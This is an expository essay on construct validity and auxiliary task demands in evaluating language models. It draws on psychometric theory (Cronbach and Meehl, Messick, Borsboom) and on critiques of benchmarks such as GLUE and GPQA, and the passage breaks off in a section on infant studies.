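# Construct validity and auxiliary demands in language model evaluation

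## What does it take to show that a test measures a capacity?

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a test score as a measure of an attribute that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety, intelligence or knowledge of grammar. Psychologists call such an attribute a construct, and they developed the idea of construct validity in the 1950s for questionnaires and ability tests. Researchers now face the same problem with language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn from large amounts of text to predict what text comes next. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, write that in both psychology and artificial intelligence, researchers want to infer a construct but can observe only the results of evaluations, meaning tasks, benchmarks and experiments. The inference can fail because an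 evaluation hides a capacity that a model has, or because it seems to show a capacity that the questions did not test.

### One wrong answer

In a test item from Hu and Levy's *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023), a researcher shows a model two sentences, (1) "Every child has studied" and (2) "Every child have studied", and asks it to reply with the number of the one that is better English. Suppose a small model replies "2". Has it failed to learn that a singular subject takes a singular verb in English?

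The model may have learned nothing that separates "has" from "have" after "every child". But its reply also depends on other things. The model has to treat the text as a question, take "better English" to mean grammatical rather than clearer or more elegant, match each number to its sentence, and output a number rather than copy out the sentence or start explaining. A model can also favour one number regardless of which sentence it labels, so Hu and Levy presented each pair in both orders to balance this out. Chance affects the reply too if the software picks the model's words at random. The score also depends on the researcher's scoring program, which may search for a "1" and miss "the first one". Auxiliary demands are requirements like these, which a method imposes but which are not part of the capacity under test.

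A reply of "1" would have been ambiguous too. Random guessing gets this item right half the time, and a model that always answers "1" gets it right whenever the good sentence comes first. The item and its answer might also have been in the model's training data.

### How a model's answer comes about

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text as context, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Hu and Levy write this as P(token | context) and treat it as the fundamental unit of what a model computes. To produce text, software picks one token from the distribution, adds it to the context, and runs the model again, repeating until the answer ends. The rule for picking a token is called the decoding method. It can be to take the most probable token every time or to draw at random in proportion to the probabilities.

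The same numbers yield a probability for a whole sentence. It is the product of the probabilities of the tokens, each conditional on the ones before it:

P(sentence) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) × …

Take the two sentences about the child, with invented numbers and one token per word. Both begin with "Every child", so that part contributes the same factor to each. Say that after "Every child" the model gives "has" a probability of 0.020 and "have" 0.001, and that "studied" then gets 0.003 after "has" and 0.004 after "have". The products are 0.00006 and 0.000004. The model rates the grammatical sentence 15 times as probable as the other. Both numbers are tiny, as they are for almost any sentence, and only the comparison matters. (In practice researchers add logarithms, which leaves the order unchanged and spares them the zeros.)

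Reading probabilities off in this way is direct probability measurement. The alternative is to question the model with a metalinguistic prompt. A prompt is the text that a person gives a model to continue, and in a metalinguistic prompt the person asks for a judgment about a piece of language. Hu and Levy illustrate the difference with the words "The keys to the cabinet". A direct measurement gives the model those five words and compares the probabilities of "is" and "are" as the next word. The metalinguistic version puts the same five words in a question about which word is most likely to follow, and compares the same two probabilities after the question. A model that performed the metalinguistic task perfectly would give identical probabilities both times, but nothing guarantees that it will. The question tests both whether the model has the pattern and whether it can report on it.

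A base model might not answer a question, because it has been trained only to predict text, not to follow instructions. It may continue the question with anything that could follow it in ordinary text, such as an answer, a second question, or the rest of a school worksheet. Developers further train most models that the public uses so that they respond to questions by answering them.

The researcher must also decide how to get an answer from the probabilities. In forced choice, the researcher fixes the possible answers and checks which one the model rates higher. In production, the model generates an answer and the researcher marks it. Suppose that sentence 1 is the good one, and that after the question the model gives "1" a probability of 0.20, "2" 0.15 and "The" 0.40, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. Forced choice compares 0.20 with 0.15 and yields a correct answer. If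 production uses the most probable token, the answer starts with "The" and may continue into a remark about children and studying, which a marker looking for a number records as a failure. If the software draws the token at random instead, it draws "1" one time in five. Hu and Frank make the general point that the distribution is the same under both methods, but production can fail to reveal what it contains, because of the decoding method or because the right answer has a low absolute probability.

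Each test combines the two decisions. Hu and Levy's question about the child is a metalinguistic prompt, which they score by forced choice between "1" and "2". Someone who types the same question into a chatbot and reads the reply is combining a metalinguistic prompt with production. Comparing the probabilities of the two bare sentences combines direct measurement with forced choice. Experiments have found that both decisions change the score, but researchers cannot always choose freely. Direct measurement needs access to the probabilities, and OpenAI stopped providing arbitrary token probabilities for one of its models. Some questions are also hard to turn into a comparison of probabilities, such as Hu and Levy's example of which of two sentences is more plausible in meaning but less well formed.

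The same model can therefore get the same pair of sentences right by direct measurement and by forced choice after a question, but wrong by production. For grammar, direct measurement may well give the true result because it lies closest to the model's computation, but that claim needs an argument. A probability is an observation, like a tick on a questionnaire, and researchers have to show what it measures.

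### When there is no criterion

Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to specify what test makers should investigate before publishing a test. The committee identified four types of validity, including a new one, construct validity. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl, then explained it in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), which distinguishes the four types by what the tester cares about.

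An employer who gives job applicants a test with blocks is interested in their later work, not their skill with blocks. To show that the test has predictive validity, the employer correlates its scores with an independent measure of that work, called the criterion. Concurrent validity also requires a criterion, but the tester obtains it at about the same time as the score, as in a study of whether a multiple-choice spelling test can replace dictation. Content validity requires no criterion. The tester defines a universe of items, such as the words on a school's spelling list, and shows that the test samples it systematically. Construct validity comes up when no criterion or universe of items adequately defines the quality being tested, so the tester has to measure it indirectly.

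Much of what people want to know about language models is a question of construct validity. A firm that wants a model to sort its mail can use correctly sorted mail as the criterion, but nobody has a criterion for grammatical knowledge. Human ratings of a model's prose don't provide one, because good prose is itself only a sign of grammatical knowledge and reflects many other things.

Cronbach and Meehl show why a tester can't establish what a test measures just by picking a criterion to check it against. In their example, a psychologist wonders whether people who count the dots in a test figure are showing "compulsive rigidity", and uses psychiatrists' ratings of that trait as the criterion. One patient does not count the dots, yet the psychiatrist has rated him rigid. When questioned, the psychiatrist says he found the man rather easy-going, but decided on the rating because the man leaned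 over to straighten a crooked desk blotter. Straightening a blotter isn't clearly better evidence of rigidity than counting dots, since each is a small sample of the behaviour in question. Checking the psychiatrist's ratings against some better criterion would only raise the same question about that criterion.

A measure can even come to be trusted over the criterion it was first checked against, as thermometers are now trusted over touch. People first judged heat by touch, and they took an interest in the mercury column because it roughly agreed with what they felt. They then found that different observers agreed on its readings and that samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading. Eventually the kinetic theory of heat explained why mercury expands.

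A pattern of findings takes the place of the criterion. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test X whose scores correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation.) That figure needs no interpretation if X is used only to predict sweating. But the claim that X measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence, because X might instead measure academic ambition, and ambitious students might sweat over exams too. In the example, scores on X also correlate .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, and .68 with an existing anxiety scale. Patients with anxiety states score higher on average than people without a diagnosis, and psychopathic patients score lowest. X has almost no correlation with social class, vocational aims or values, although a measure of ambition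 should correlate with them. These findings are consistent with the anxiety interpretation and count against the ambition interpretation.

Campbell and Fiske gave the two halves of this argument their present names a few years later, in 1959. Convergent validity is the agreement between measures of the same construct, and discriminant validity is the requirement that measures of different constructs stay suitably apart. Both require more than one method of measurement. *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* (Schimmack, 2021), which recounts this history, shows why with data in which mothers, fathers and teachers rated the same children on two items from a checklist for attention disorders, whether the child listens and whether the child is organised. Ratings by two different people correlated .42 on average when they rated the same item and .40 when they rated different items, so the items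 barely measure different things. When one person rated both items, the correlation was .64, so the ratings depended more on the rater than on the item. Two multiple-choice benchmarks for language models could similarly correlate because both require the model to pick a letter, and the correlation would be poor evidence that they measure a common capacity.

### The nomological network

Palm sweating, fraternity brothers' ratings and psychiatric diagnoses can all be evidence about the same anxiety test because a theory of anxiety connects them. Cronbach and Meehl call such a theory a nomological network, meaning an interlocking system of laws. These laws may be statistical, and they link observations to one another, constructs to observations, or constructs to one another. On this view, saying what a construct is means stating the laws in which it occurs. A construct is admissible only if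 at least some laws in its network involve observable things. Learning more about it means adding laws or making the existing ones more definite.

Consider a small network of laws about subject-verb agreement in a language model. A model that has the pattern should give "has" more probability than "have" after "every child". It should also give the correct verb more probability when the subject is a noun it has seldom seen in that role, and when another noun comes between subject and verb, as in "the keys to the cabinet are". It should write prose with few agreement errors. These laws link the construct to observations. A law that models with verb agreement also tend to get pronouns right ("the girls hurt themselves") would link it to a second construct. The question about better English is connected to the network less directly, because agreement predicts the right reply only in combination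 with understanding the question, matching numbers to sentences and keeping to the format.

When a prediction fails, Cronbach and Meehl allow three readings: the test does not measure the construct, the theory behind the prediction is wrong, or the experiment did not test the prediction properly. A reply of "2" therefore counts against all the assumptions behind the prediction of "1" taken together. A researcher can attribute the failure to agreement only with independent evidence that the model understands such questions and handles the format. Cronbach and Meehl also insist that anyone who revises the theory after a failure must gather fresh data to test the revision. Similarly, explaining a wrong answer as a misread question is a new claim that needs its own test.

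Cronbach and Meehl admit that psychologists' networks are loose. Their best example is the Pd scale of the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. Its makers derived the scale from hospital patients diagnosed with psychopathic personality. High scores then turned up among Minnesota hunters who had carelessly shot someone, professional actors, and high school students whose peers thought them irresponsible. Clinicians who knew the scale would have guessed these results, which counts in its favour. Yet Cronbach and Meehl challenge the reader to write a short description of behaviour that covers both the hunters and the actors. The construct connects the findings, but its meaning is only as definite as the laws it appears in. Psychologists can also disagree about those laws. If one uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence can convince the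 first that a test doesn't measure aggressiveness and the second that it does. These problems are probably worse for language models, because the laws that give a word like "reasoning" its meaning come from the study of people.

### What counts as evidence

Cronbach and Meehl treat correlations with other tests as one of several kinds of evidence, all of which require judgment to interpret. Another kind is differences between groups. If a scale measures attitudes toward the church, church members should score differently from people who never go, and the scale would be in serious doubt if they did not. But too close a match is also suspicious. An intelligence test item that correlated .95 with age among schoolchildren would be measuring age. Similarly, a test of English grammar should separate models trained on a lot of English text from models trained on little, but if it only sorted models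 by amount of training, it would be unclear what the test added.

Evidence from internal structure comes from the relations among a test's own items. Under a theory that dominance is one general tendency, items about dominant behaviour should correlate with each other. But high correlations alone do not show that the items measure the intended capacity, because an irrelevant factor that affects all of them can also make them correlate. On one test of interpreting data, a tendency to answer "probably true" instead of "certainly true", regardless of the item's content, strongly influenced the scores. Similarly, a language model that tends to answer "1" when asked which of two sentences is grammatical would be spuriously consistent across hundreds of items if the grammatical sentence always came first.

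Studies of change examine what moves a test score. Cronbach and Meehl value a retest after a deliberate intervention more than a plain retest. If people's scores on a personality test swing widely between the instruction to tell the truth and the instruction to impress an employer, the score is limited as evidence of their typical behaviour. Cronbach and Meehl also discuss coaching, using a distinction from the psychologist Harold Gulliksen. If coaching improves both a pupil's test score and their intellectual work at school, that counts in the test's favour, but if it improves only the score, the test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning. A language model could similarly be trained further on items in the test's format. If its accuracy on the test rose but agreement errors stayed as common as before in its ordinary prose, the training would have taught it the format.

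Another way to learn what a test measures is to study process, which means watching how people arrive at their answers. Suppose a test is meant to measure mathematical competence, but observation shows that students often misread the questions. Some of the low scorers may then be competent at mathematics but poor at reading, which nobody could discover from the total score. Cronbach and Meehl consider such observation one of the best informal ways to find out what a test depends on. They cite a navy aptitude test that was found in this way to involve two separate abilities, spatial visualisation and mathematical reasoning.

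They also recommend examining closely how scores are calculated. So-called empathy tests gave a judge credit for predicting how a briefly observed person would fill in a questionnaire. A mathematical analysis showed that the scores depended on several attributes of the judge that affect how the judge perceives anybody, so they could not be taken as evidence of insight into the particular person. Scoring a language model's answers by their probability can mislead in a similar way. Each additional token multiplies the total probability by a factor of at most 1, so a long answer tends to have a lower total probability than a short one, whatever the question. Hu and Frank averaged log probabilities over tokens in one of their tasks because the answers could differ in length.

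### Putting a number on it

Cronbach and Meehl wanted validation to estimate how valid a test is, rather than end in the verdict that it "is valid". In principle, the degree of validity is the proportion of the variance in test scores that the construct accounts for. Variance measures how widely scores spread around their average, and its reliable part is the part that isn't random noise. The square of the correlation between two variables gives the share of one variable's variance that a straight-line relation with the other accounts for.

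Their worked example is a test of creativity, which they define as having nothing to do with knowledge. The test correlates .40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. The square of .40 is .16, so at least 16 per cent of the test's reliable variance is irrelevant to creativity. At most 84 per cent is relevant, and possibly much less, since the test may also measure other irrelevant things that the arithmetic test does not. To estimate the lower bound, they use Maier's "hatrack", a laboratory problem in which people improvise a hat rack from a few simple materials. It is hardly an ideal measure of creativity, but it is somewhat relevant. If the test correlates .60 with success on the problem, the square is .36, which suggests that at least 36 per cent of the variance is relevant. The estimate of the relevant share then lies between 36 and 84 per cent, and further studies would narrow it.

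Cronbach and Meehl call the lower bound tentative because the test might overlap with the irrelevant part of the laboratory problem. Suppose that patience with odd tasks, as well as creativity, helps people solve the hat rack problem, and that patience also helps them on the written test. Some of the 36 per cent would then reflect patience rather than creativity, and in the worst case all of it would. The upper bound looks firmer, though it assumes that creativity doesn't affect the arithmetic scores.

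The same calculation is harder to justify for language models, with an auxiliary demand in place of arithmetic. A researcher could correlate many models' scores on the grammar question with their scores on a task that requires only following a format, then square the correlation to estimate the share of variance in the grammar scores that is irrelevant to grammar. But this assumes that the two abilities are independent, as creativity and arithmetic were by definition. Models that had more training are likely to be better at both grammar and formats, so part of the correlation would reflect that common cause. Unlike the 16 per cent in the creativity example, the result would therefore not be a lower bound on the irrelevant share. The method also depends on variance between test-takers, so it can't be used to interpret one wrong answer from a single model.

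Schimmack complains that few psychologists have followed the 1955 advice to quantify construct validity, and that most articles merely state that a measure has it, as if it were a yes-or-no matter. He takes the limited evidence from studies with several methods to suggest that about 30 to 50 per cent of the variance in rating scales is valid. He recommends measuring each construct with at least three independent methods, because if there are only two and they correlate at .40, researchers can't tell which one is weak.

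### Too little and too much

In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick divided the ways a test can fail into two kinds. The first is construct underrepresentation, in which the test is too narrow and leaves out important parts of the construct. The second is construct-irrelevant variance, in which the test is too broad, so scores also vary for reasons unrelated to the construct. Most tests have both problems to some degree.

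A model could prefer "has" in "Every child has studied" merely because "has" often follows "child". It would pass every item in which the subject is right next to the verb, but fail on "the keys to the cabinet are", where the singular noun "cabinet" comes between the plural subject and the verb. If a test included only items of the first type, its results would wrongly suggest that the model had learned subject-verb agreement.

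Messick divides irrelevant variance further, into difficulty and easiness. A test of subject knowledge with a heavy reading load is irrelevantly difficult for poor readers, so their scores are too low. A reading test is irrelevantly easy for someone who already knows the passage or can exploit a clue in the format, so that person's score is too high. The instruction to reply with a number adds irrelevant difficulty for a model that has trouble with formats, while a test item the model has memorised is irrelevantly easy. An evaluation can have both problems at once, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

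What counts as irrelevant in this scheme depends on the construct, a matter Messick calls "tricky and contentious". Skill in communicating mathematical ideas may be irrelevant to mathematical knowledge, but it is part of "mathematical power" as an American teachers' council has defined it. A demand can also lead to a wrong conclusion without causing any variance. If having to reply with a number lowered every model's score by the same ten points, comparisons between the models would still be sound. But if those ten points brought one model down to chance, it would be wrong to claim that the model lacks agreement.

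### Judgment or cause

For Messick, validity is an overall judgment about how well evidence and theory support the interpretation of scores and the actions that people base on them. This judgment also takes in the social consequences of testing. Validity is therefore a property of how people interpret and use scores rather than of the test itself. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, think that this line of theory is mistaken. On their account, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variation in the outcomes of the measurement. This definition doesn't depend on anyone's judgment or on a network of theoretical relations, so a test's validity is a fact about the world, like whether a thermometer responds to heat, and people can be wrong about it.

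A hypothetical case shows the appeal of the causal definition. Suppose an evaluation is presented as a grammar test, but its score depends only on how well a model follows a format. Larger models are better at both grammar and following formats, so the scores would correlate with every sound measure of grammar and fit a loose network of expectations about which models are good at what. The evaluation would still not measure grammar, and the causal definition rules it out directly because grammar has no effect on the score. A defender of Cronbach and Meehl can rightly answer that discriminant evidence exists to catch such cases, but it catches this one only if someone thinks to compare the scores with a pure test of format.

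Taken strictly, though, the definition requires that the attribute exist, and it is far from settled whether a language model has a single attribute called "grammatical knowledge" or separate patterns for verbs, pronouns and so on. If the patterns are separate, no test measures grammatical knowledge as a whole, although tests of individual patterns could still be valid. The definition also allows auxiliary demands to have a large effect on scores. The question about the child satisfies it as long as differences in agreement have some causal effect on the replies, even if understanding the question and keeping to the format have a far larger effect. Working out how much each source contributes to a score still requires Cronbach and Meehl's proportions, or at least Messick's list of contaminants. It seems best to use the causal account to define what it means for a test to measure something,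 and the older account to find out whether a particular test does.

The two camps disagree less in practice than their positions suggest. Borsboom and colleagues conclude that validation should focus on the processes through which the attribute affects the score, rather than on how the attribute relates to other attributes. Cronbach and Meehl already valued watching people work through a test, and Messick considered direct study of the processes behind responses possibly the most illuminating evidence. Language models suit this kind of study better than people do, because a researcher can change one thing and rerun the same model with no memory of the first attempt. For example, the researcher can swap the sentences about the child. If the model still replies "2" now that the grammatical sentence is number 2, a bias towards that number probably produced the first answer as well.

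## What connects a language benchmark to the capacity it is named after?

Researchers usually evaluate models with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of test items with a shared scoring rule, so that different groups can compare their models. Many benchmarks are named after a capacity. GLUE, for instance, stands for General Language Understanding Evaluation. But the score only summarises how many answers were correct, and concluding from it that a model understands language requires a further argument.

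Papers that introduce benchmarks mostly leave this argument unstated. Schlangen (2019) tried to reconstruct it in *Language Tasks and Language Games*, when new datasets were appearing quickly. A search of the 2018 papers from two leading language processing conferences returned 94 hits for "introduce new dataset" and 101 for "introduce new task". *Targeting the Benchmark* (2021) is a shorter version of the paper with a different emphasis.

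### The argument step by step

Schlangen defines a language task as a mapping from inputs to outputs, with natural language on at least one side. Translation maps sentences in one language to sentences in another, and the question about "Every child has studied" maps a pair of sentences to a number. Researchers specify the mapping with an informal description, which relies on notions the task itself doesn't define, such as what counts as a translation. Nobody can write out the whole mapping, so researchers collect a dataset of examples, and to do this they have to turn the description into an instruction for annotators. The instruction can change the question slightly. If the task is to decide whether sentence B follows from sentence A, annotators might have to mark whether B could normally describe any situation that A describes well.

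The argument then runs as follows:

1. The dataset D is a good sample of the task T.
2. To be good at T, an agent must have a certain set of capacities, C_T.
3. Competent language users have these capacities and draw on them when they use language. In symbols, C_T ⊆ C_L, where C_L is the full set of a competent user's capacities.
4. A model that does well at T has therefore captured part of C_L, which is progress towards modelling competent language use.

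On this reasoning, any task that requires an interesting set of capacities C_T is a good task, and this encourages researchers to list as many capacities as possible. The paper that introduced a well-known dataset of questions about images listed object detection ("How many bikes are there?"), activity recognition ("Is this man crying?") and common sense, among others. A long list makes the task look important, but it also makes a wrong answer harder to interpret, because any capacity on the list could be the missing one.

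### Is the dataset a good sample of the task?

Schlangen distinguishes verifying a dataset, which means checking that each answer is correct for its input, from validating it, which means arguing that the examples represent the task. A set of giraffe photographs with accurate captions would pass verification but would be a poor sample of image description in general, though it might be a good sample of the narrower task of describing giraffes.

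Verification requires a task clear enough to have correct answers, but annotators who judge whether one sentence follows from another can disagree without either being wrong. Validation is even less formal. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, gives a recent example of how it can fail. Some benchmarks reuse questions from AIME, an American mathematics exam that forbids calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's results on them would not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

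Another way to challenge a dataset is to withhold something the task should require and see whether a model succeeds anyway. Suppose that in a set of statements about images, the true statements are exactly the ones that mention giraffes. A model can get every item right without the images by looking for giraffe words. Something similar happened with the 2015 dataset of questions about images. Models without access to the images soon performed competitively on it, and in 2017 other researchers built a less biased dataset for the same task.

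Such a result is primarily evidence against the dataset, not the task, since better data may remove the shortcut. It also doesn't show how a model that does receive the images gets its answers. Schlangen notes that people might still need to look at the pictures, because they wouldn't pick up the statistical pattern. The same items could then test vision well in people but poorly in models.

### One ability "and nothing else"

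In the 2021 version of the argument, Schlangen says that translation is valuable because people want translations, whereas a benchmark task is valuable only insofar as it measures one ability "(and nothing else)" and separates stronger learners from weaker ones.

This requires more than step 2, the claim that nobody can be good at T without the capacities in C_T. If that claim is true, success is evidence of all those capacities, but failure shows only that something is missing, as with the question about the child. To infer from failure that a model lacks agreement, a researcher needs the converse claim that agreement is enough for success, which holds only if the task tests nothing else.

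No task could meet this standard if it were taken literally, because every test-taker has to take in a question and give an answer. But the condition about separating learners suggests a more workable reading. If all the models in a comparison can follow the instruction and output a number, these requirements won't affect which of them scores higher.

The argument also depends on how well it describes the capacities. Researchers can learn something by testing the claim that a task requires working out the syntactic structure of a sentence, because that claim could be false, whereas it is trivially true that a task requires the ability to do that task. Subramonian, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *It Takes Two to Tango*, object that earlier work, including Schlangen's, assumed that people understand tasks in the same way. They asked 46 practitioners to rate how clearly and consistently the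 field defines eight common tasks, from 1 (poorly) to 6 (well). Machine translation had the highest average rating, at 5.26. Natural language inference, which is deciding whether one sentence follows from another, had the lowest, at 3.93, with individual ratings from 2 to 6.

These impressions come from a small sample, mostly of academics, but the papers behind popular benchmarks support them. Two summarisation benchmarks were both meant to test language understanding. In one paper, this involved generating novel language and handling various domains, while in the other it involved knowledge from outside the benchmark. If researchers disagree about what belongs in C_T, they will also disagree about what a score on T is evidence of.

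Schlangen adds two properties that a strong benchmark would have. Separability means that the capacities a task requires can be separated from the rest of language competence, so that researchers can model them without harming the rest. Exhaustivity means that the task involves every part of a capacity, so that a model of the capacity built for this task would also work for any other task that needs it. A lack of exhaustivity corresponds to Messick's construct underrepresentation, and a task that requires anything besides the capacity corresponds to his construct-irrelevant variance.

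### From a handful of tasks to general ability

Benchmarks such as GLUE combine several tasks to support a claim about language understanding as a whole. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue that a limited set of tasks cannot support such a claim. They compare these benchmarks to a museum in a children's book that is supposed to contain everything in the world. The museum has rooms for particular things, such as carrots and things that can tickle you, but its door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

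They argue that GLUE's selection of tasks is similarly haphazard. Its creators gathered 30 proposals through an informal survey of colleagues, then filtered them mainly for practical reasons, such as licensing, complex formats and whether existing models left enough room for improvement. The resulting benchmark has two tasks about single sentences, two about similarity and paraphrase, and four about inference. Nothing in it explores pragmatics, which is how context affects what a speaker means. GLUE also mixes knowledge of English with knowledge of the world, so a low score could reflect a lack of either. Yet in 2021 Microsoft described its model's better-than-human score on SuperGLUE, the successor to GLUE, as an important milestone toward general AI.

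Raji and colleagues conclude that no dataset can measure general ability, however many tasks it includes. Their evidence seems to support only the narrower conclusion that adding tasks is not enough without a theory of what to sample. Every test is a finite sample, but a systematic one can support a broad claim. For example, a test of words drawn systematically from a school's spelling list can show how well a pupil knows the whole list. GLUE has no such list and no theory of which skills make up language understanding, so it is unclear what its tasks are a sample of. A good theory could fix that. Until there is one, it is sensible to follow Raji and colleagues' advice to keep benchmarks for concrete, well-scoped tasks and study broader abilities with other methods, such as audits, error analysis and systematically designed test suites.

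Schlangen's argument also needs an assumption he calls transferability, which is that a model can use what it learns about a capacity from one task in other tasks that need the same capacity. *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021) drew on 107 papers from across machine learning to separate problems within a benchmark from problems in extending its results to other tasks. One feared problem within benchmarks was that models would adapt to the particular items in a reused test set. The paper found little or no sign of this, even in popular test sets that researchers had reused for up to a decade, such as ImageNet for images and SQuAD for reading comprehension. The relationships between different datasets were not yet well understood.

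### When models stopped training on the benchmark

Schlangen was writing about models that learned from one part of a benchmark's dataset and were tested on the rest. Intelligence tests, by contrast, examine people who already function without them. With these benchmarks, a researcher could ask only "to what extent can algorithm A learn c from dataset D?", not how far a system possesses a capacity.

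Practice has changed since then, so part of the argument may no longer hold. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) describes a shift from testing models on data like their training data, to adapting large pretrained models to each task, to using models that handle many tasks without such adaptation. The benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed fit this account, since 275 supply only test items, while 147 include training examples as well.

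An unrepresentative dataset gives a misleading score even if the model never trains on it. But such a model can't learn shortcuts from the dataset, such as that statements about giraffes are true. *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024) reports that simple features predict the answers to benchmarks for language models. This shows that shortcuts exist, but not that a given model uses them. A bigger worry is that the model's general training data may have contained the test items. Models do significantly worse on newly written questions similar to those in GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, and Bean and colleagues take this as a likely sign of contamination. The reassuring findings about reused test sets came from an earlier kind of model and may not apply here.

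Step 2 also still holds, but C_T has grown. A model trained on thousands of labelled sentence pairs learned the task and its labels from those pairs. A general model has to work them out from a prompt, perhaps with a few examples. C_T therefore now includes understanding the instruction and keeping to the format, which makes "nothing else" harder to achieve than it was in 2021.

Some of these additions make step 3 false. For example, many competent speakers of English can't write JSON, a strict notation that programs use to exchange data. A benchmark that demands answers in JSON therefore requires something that isn't in C_L.

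Step 4 changes the most. When every group trained on the same data, a higher score suggested that a new model design was better at learning the capacity. General models differ in data, size and training at once, so a higher score gives little indication of which difference mattered. But researchers can now ask how far a system possesses a capacity, a question Schlangen ruled out. Transferability becomes a question of whether models that score well on one task also do well on others that need the same capacity. Researchers can check this only by testing models on those other tasks too.

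### What benchmark papers report

Bean and colleagues examined how often papers make any of this explicit. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, covering 2018 to 2024 for three conferences and 2020 to 2024 for the others. A keyword search of titles and abstracts narrowed these to 2,189 articles. GPT-4o mini cut the set to 522, from which 29 expert reviewers chose the final 445. For each article, a reviewer answered many questions about the phenomenon (roughly, the target capacity), the task, the scoring and the claims.

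Two reviewers independently coded a random sample of 46 articles. Their agreement averaged .524 on a measure called the Brennan–Prediger kappa, which corrects for lucky matches:

kappa = (P − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

P is the share of cases in which the reviewers agree, and k is the number of possible answers. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 is the average expected if reviewers picked answers uniformly at random. An average of .524 is moderate, but agreement varied widely between questions.

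| Finding | Share of benchmarks | Agreement on the question (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Article defines the phenomenon | 78.2% | .073 |
| Definition is contested (among articles that give one) | 47.8% | .317 |
| Article offers evidence of construct validity | 53.4% | .305 |
| Article compares results with those of similar benchmarks | 35.2% | .220 |
| At least some items require a structured output format, such as JSON | 21.1% | .707 |
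| Article uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% | not reported |

The 78.2% figure is not very reliable, because two reviewers agreed on whether an article defined its phenomenon only 53.7% of the time. If each had independently answered yes at random 78.2% of the time, they would have agreed in about 66% of cases. Apparently even experts don't share a standard for what counts as a definition. The figure for output formats is more reliable, although the reviewers could tick several formats and a partial overlap counted as agreement.

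The category "evidence of construct validity" was also lenient, since it included articles that merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. Only about a third of the articles compared their benchmark with similar ones, which is closer to what psychologists mean by convergent validity.

*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites the review's finding that more than half of the benchmarks have a contested definition of what they measure, or none, and concludes that the systematic lack of validation makes many benchmarks largely useless. This conclusion seems too strong. "Reasoning" is a contested word, but a benchmark can still use one sense of it and test that well. A benchmark without reported evidence of validity may be sound, even if its users have little reason to trust it yet.

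The review also covers only conference papers through 2024, so it misses later benchmarks, those in specialised venues, and those that companies released without peer review. In a check on 50 articles, GPT-4o mini wrongly excluded one of the nine that belonged in the review. Outside the double-coded sample, one primary reviewer provided the answers for each article. Still, these problems are unlikely to explain the main result, that nearly every article had a weakness somewhere in the chain from phenomenon to claim.

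### Fitting the claim to the evidence

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, trace much of the trouble to benchmark makers often going straight from a background concept to a measuring instrument. A background concept includes all the meanings that people attach to an idea. In their framework, adapted from political science, it is first turned into a systematized concept, an explicit definition that connects the idea to things people can observe, before anyone builds an instrument and takes measurements. MATH and FrontierMath, for example, both serve as tests of mathematical reasoning, but MATH's definition concerns problem-solving, while FrontierMath's concerns possible contributions to mathematical research. A written definition would let a teacher or a mathematician dispute the concept without having to study the scoring rules. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating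 GenAI Systems* (2026) provides a template for writing such definitions and a worksheet for checking them.

Salaudeen and colleagues start instead with the claim somebody wants to make. Their main example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The most modest claim is that a model can answer such questions. To support it, researchers must show that the items cover the subjects properly and that the result holds in the settings the claim is about.

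A broader claim, that the model can answer graduate-level science questions in general, also requires evidence that GPQA scores predict results on other assessments, such as real graduate exams. The paper that introduced GPQA provides none. If the scores did predict exam results, people could use them to make those predictions without settling what GPQA measures. The broadest claim, that the model has a general ability to reason, requires evidence that GPQA scores agree with other measures of reasoning and don't simply reflect specialist knowledge or memorisation. It remains unclear whether the scores meet these conditions.

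Models have since come close to the maximum score. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) reports a best result of 94.6% in April 2026 on GPQA Diamond, a subset of the questions. Contamination aside, a score this high is good evidence for the modest claim. The finding in the paper's title is a reason for caution about the broadest claim, since a general ability to reason about science should presumably help with forecasting too.

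This approach is appealing because an imperfect benchmark can still support a modest claim. It helps less with constructs such as reasoning, for which Salaudeen and colleagues think researchers need a nomological network but usually lack one. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) faced a related difficulty when it used the framework to grade published evaluations. It left out criterion validity because the constructs it considered have no established gold standard.

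## What makes a demand auxiliary?

The idea that a test can demand more than the capacity it targets is older than language models. Linguists and developmental psychologists developed most of it, and researchers who test models have borrowed their terms.

In the 1960s the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence from performance. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) recounts his argument that people can produce and understand an unlimited number of sentences because they follow grammatical rules without being aware of them. Competence is internal knowledge of these rules, and performance is what people do with it on a given occasion. Someone who loses track of a long sentence and ends it with the wrong verb has performed badly but probably still knows the rule.

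### Infants who look and toddlers who search

Infants are poor at planning, remembering and controlling their actions, so a test that requires these skills may reveal little about what they know. Psychologists therefore developed a method that mostly avoids these demands. They show infants an event and time how long the infants look. Hood and colleagues explain in *Predicting the outcomes of physical events* that infants often look longer at events that seem to break physical laws, such as one solid object passing through another.

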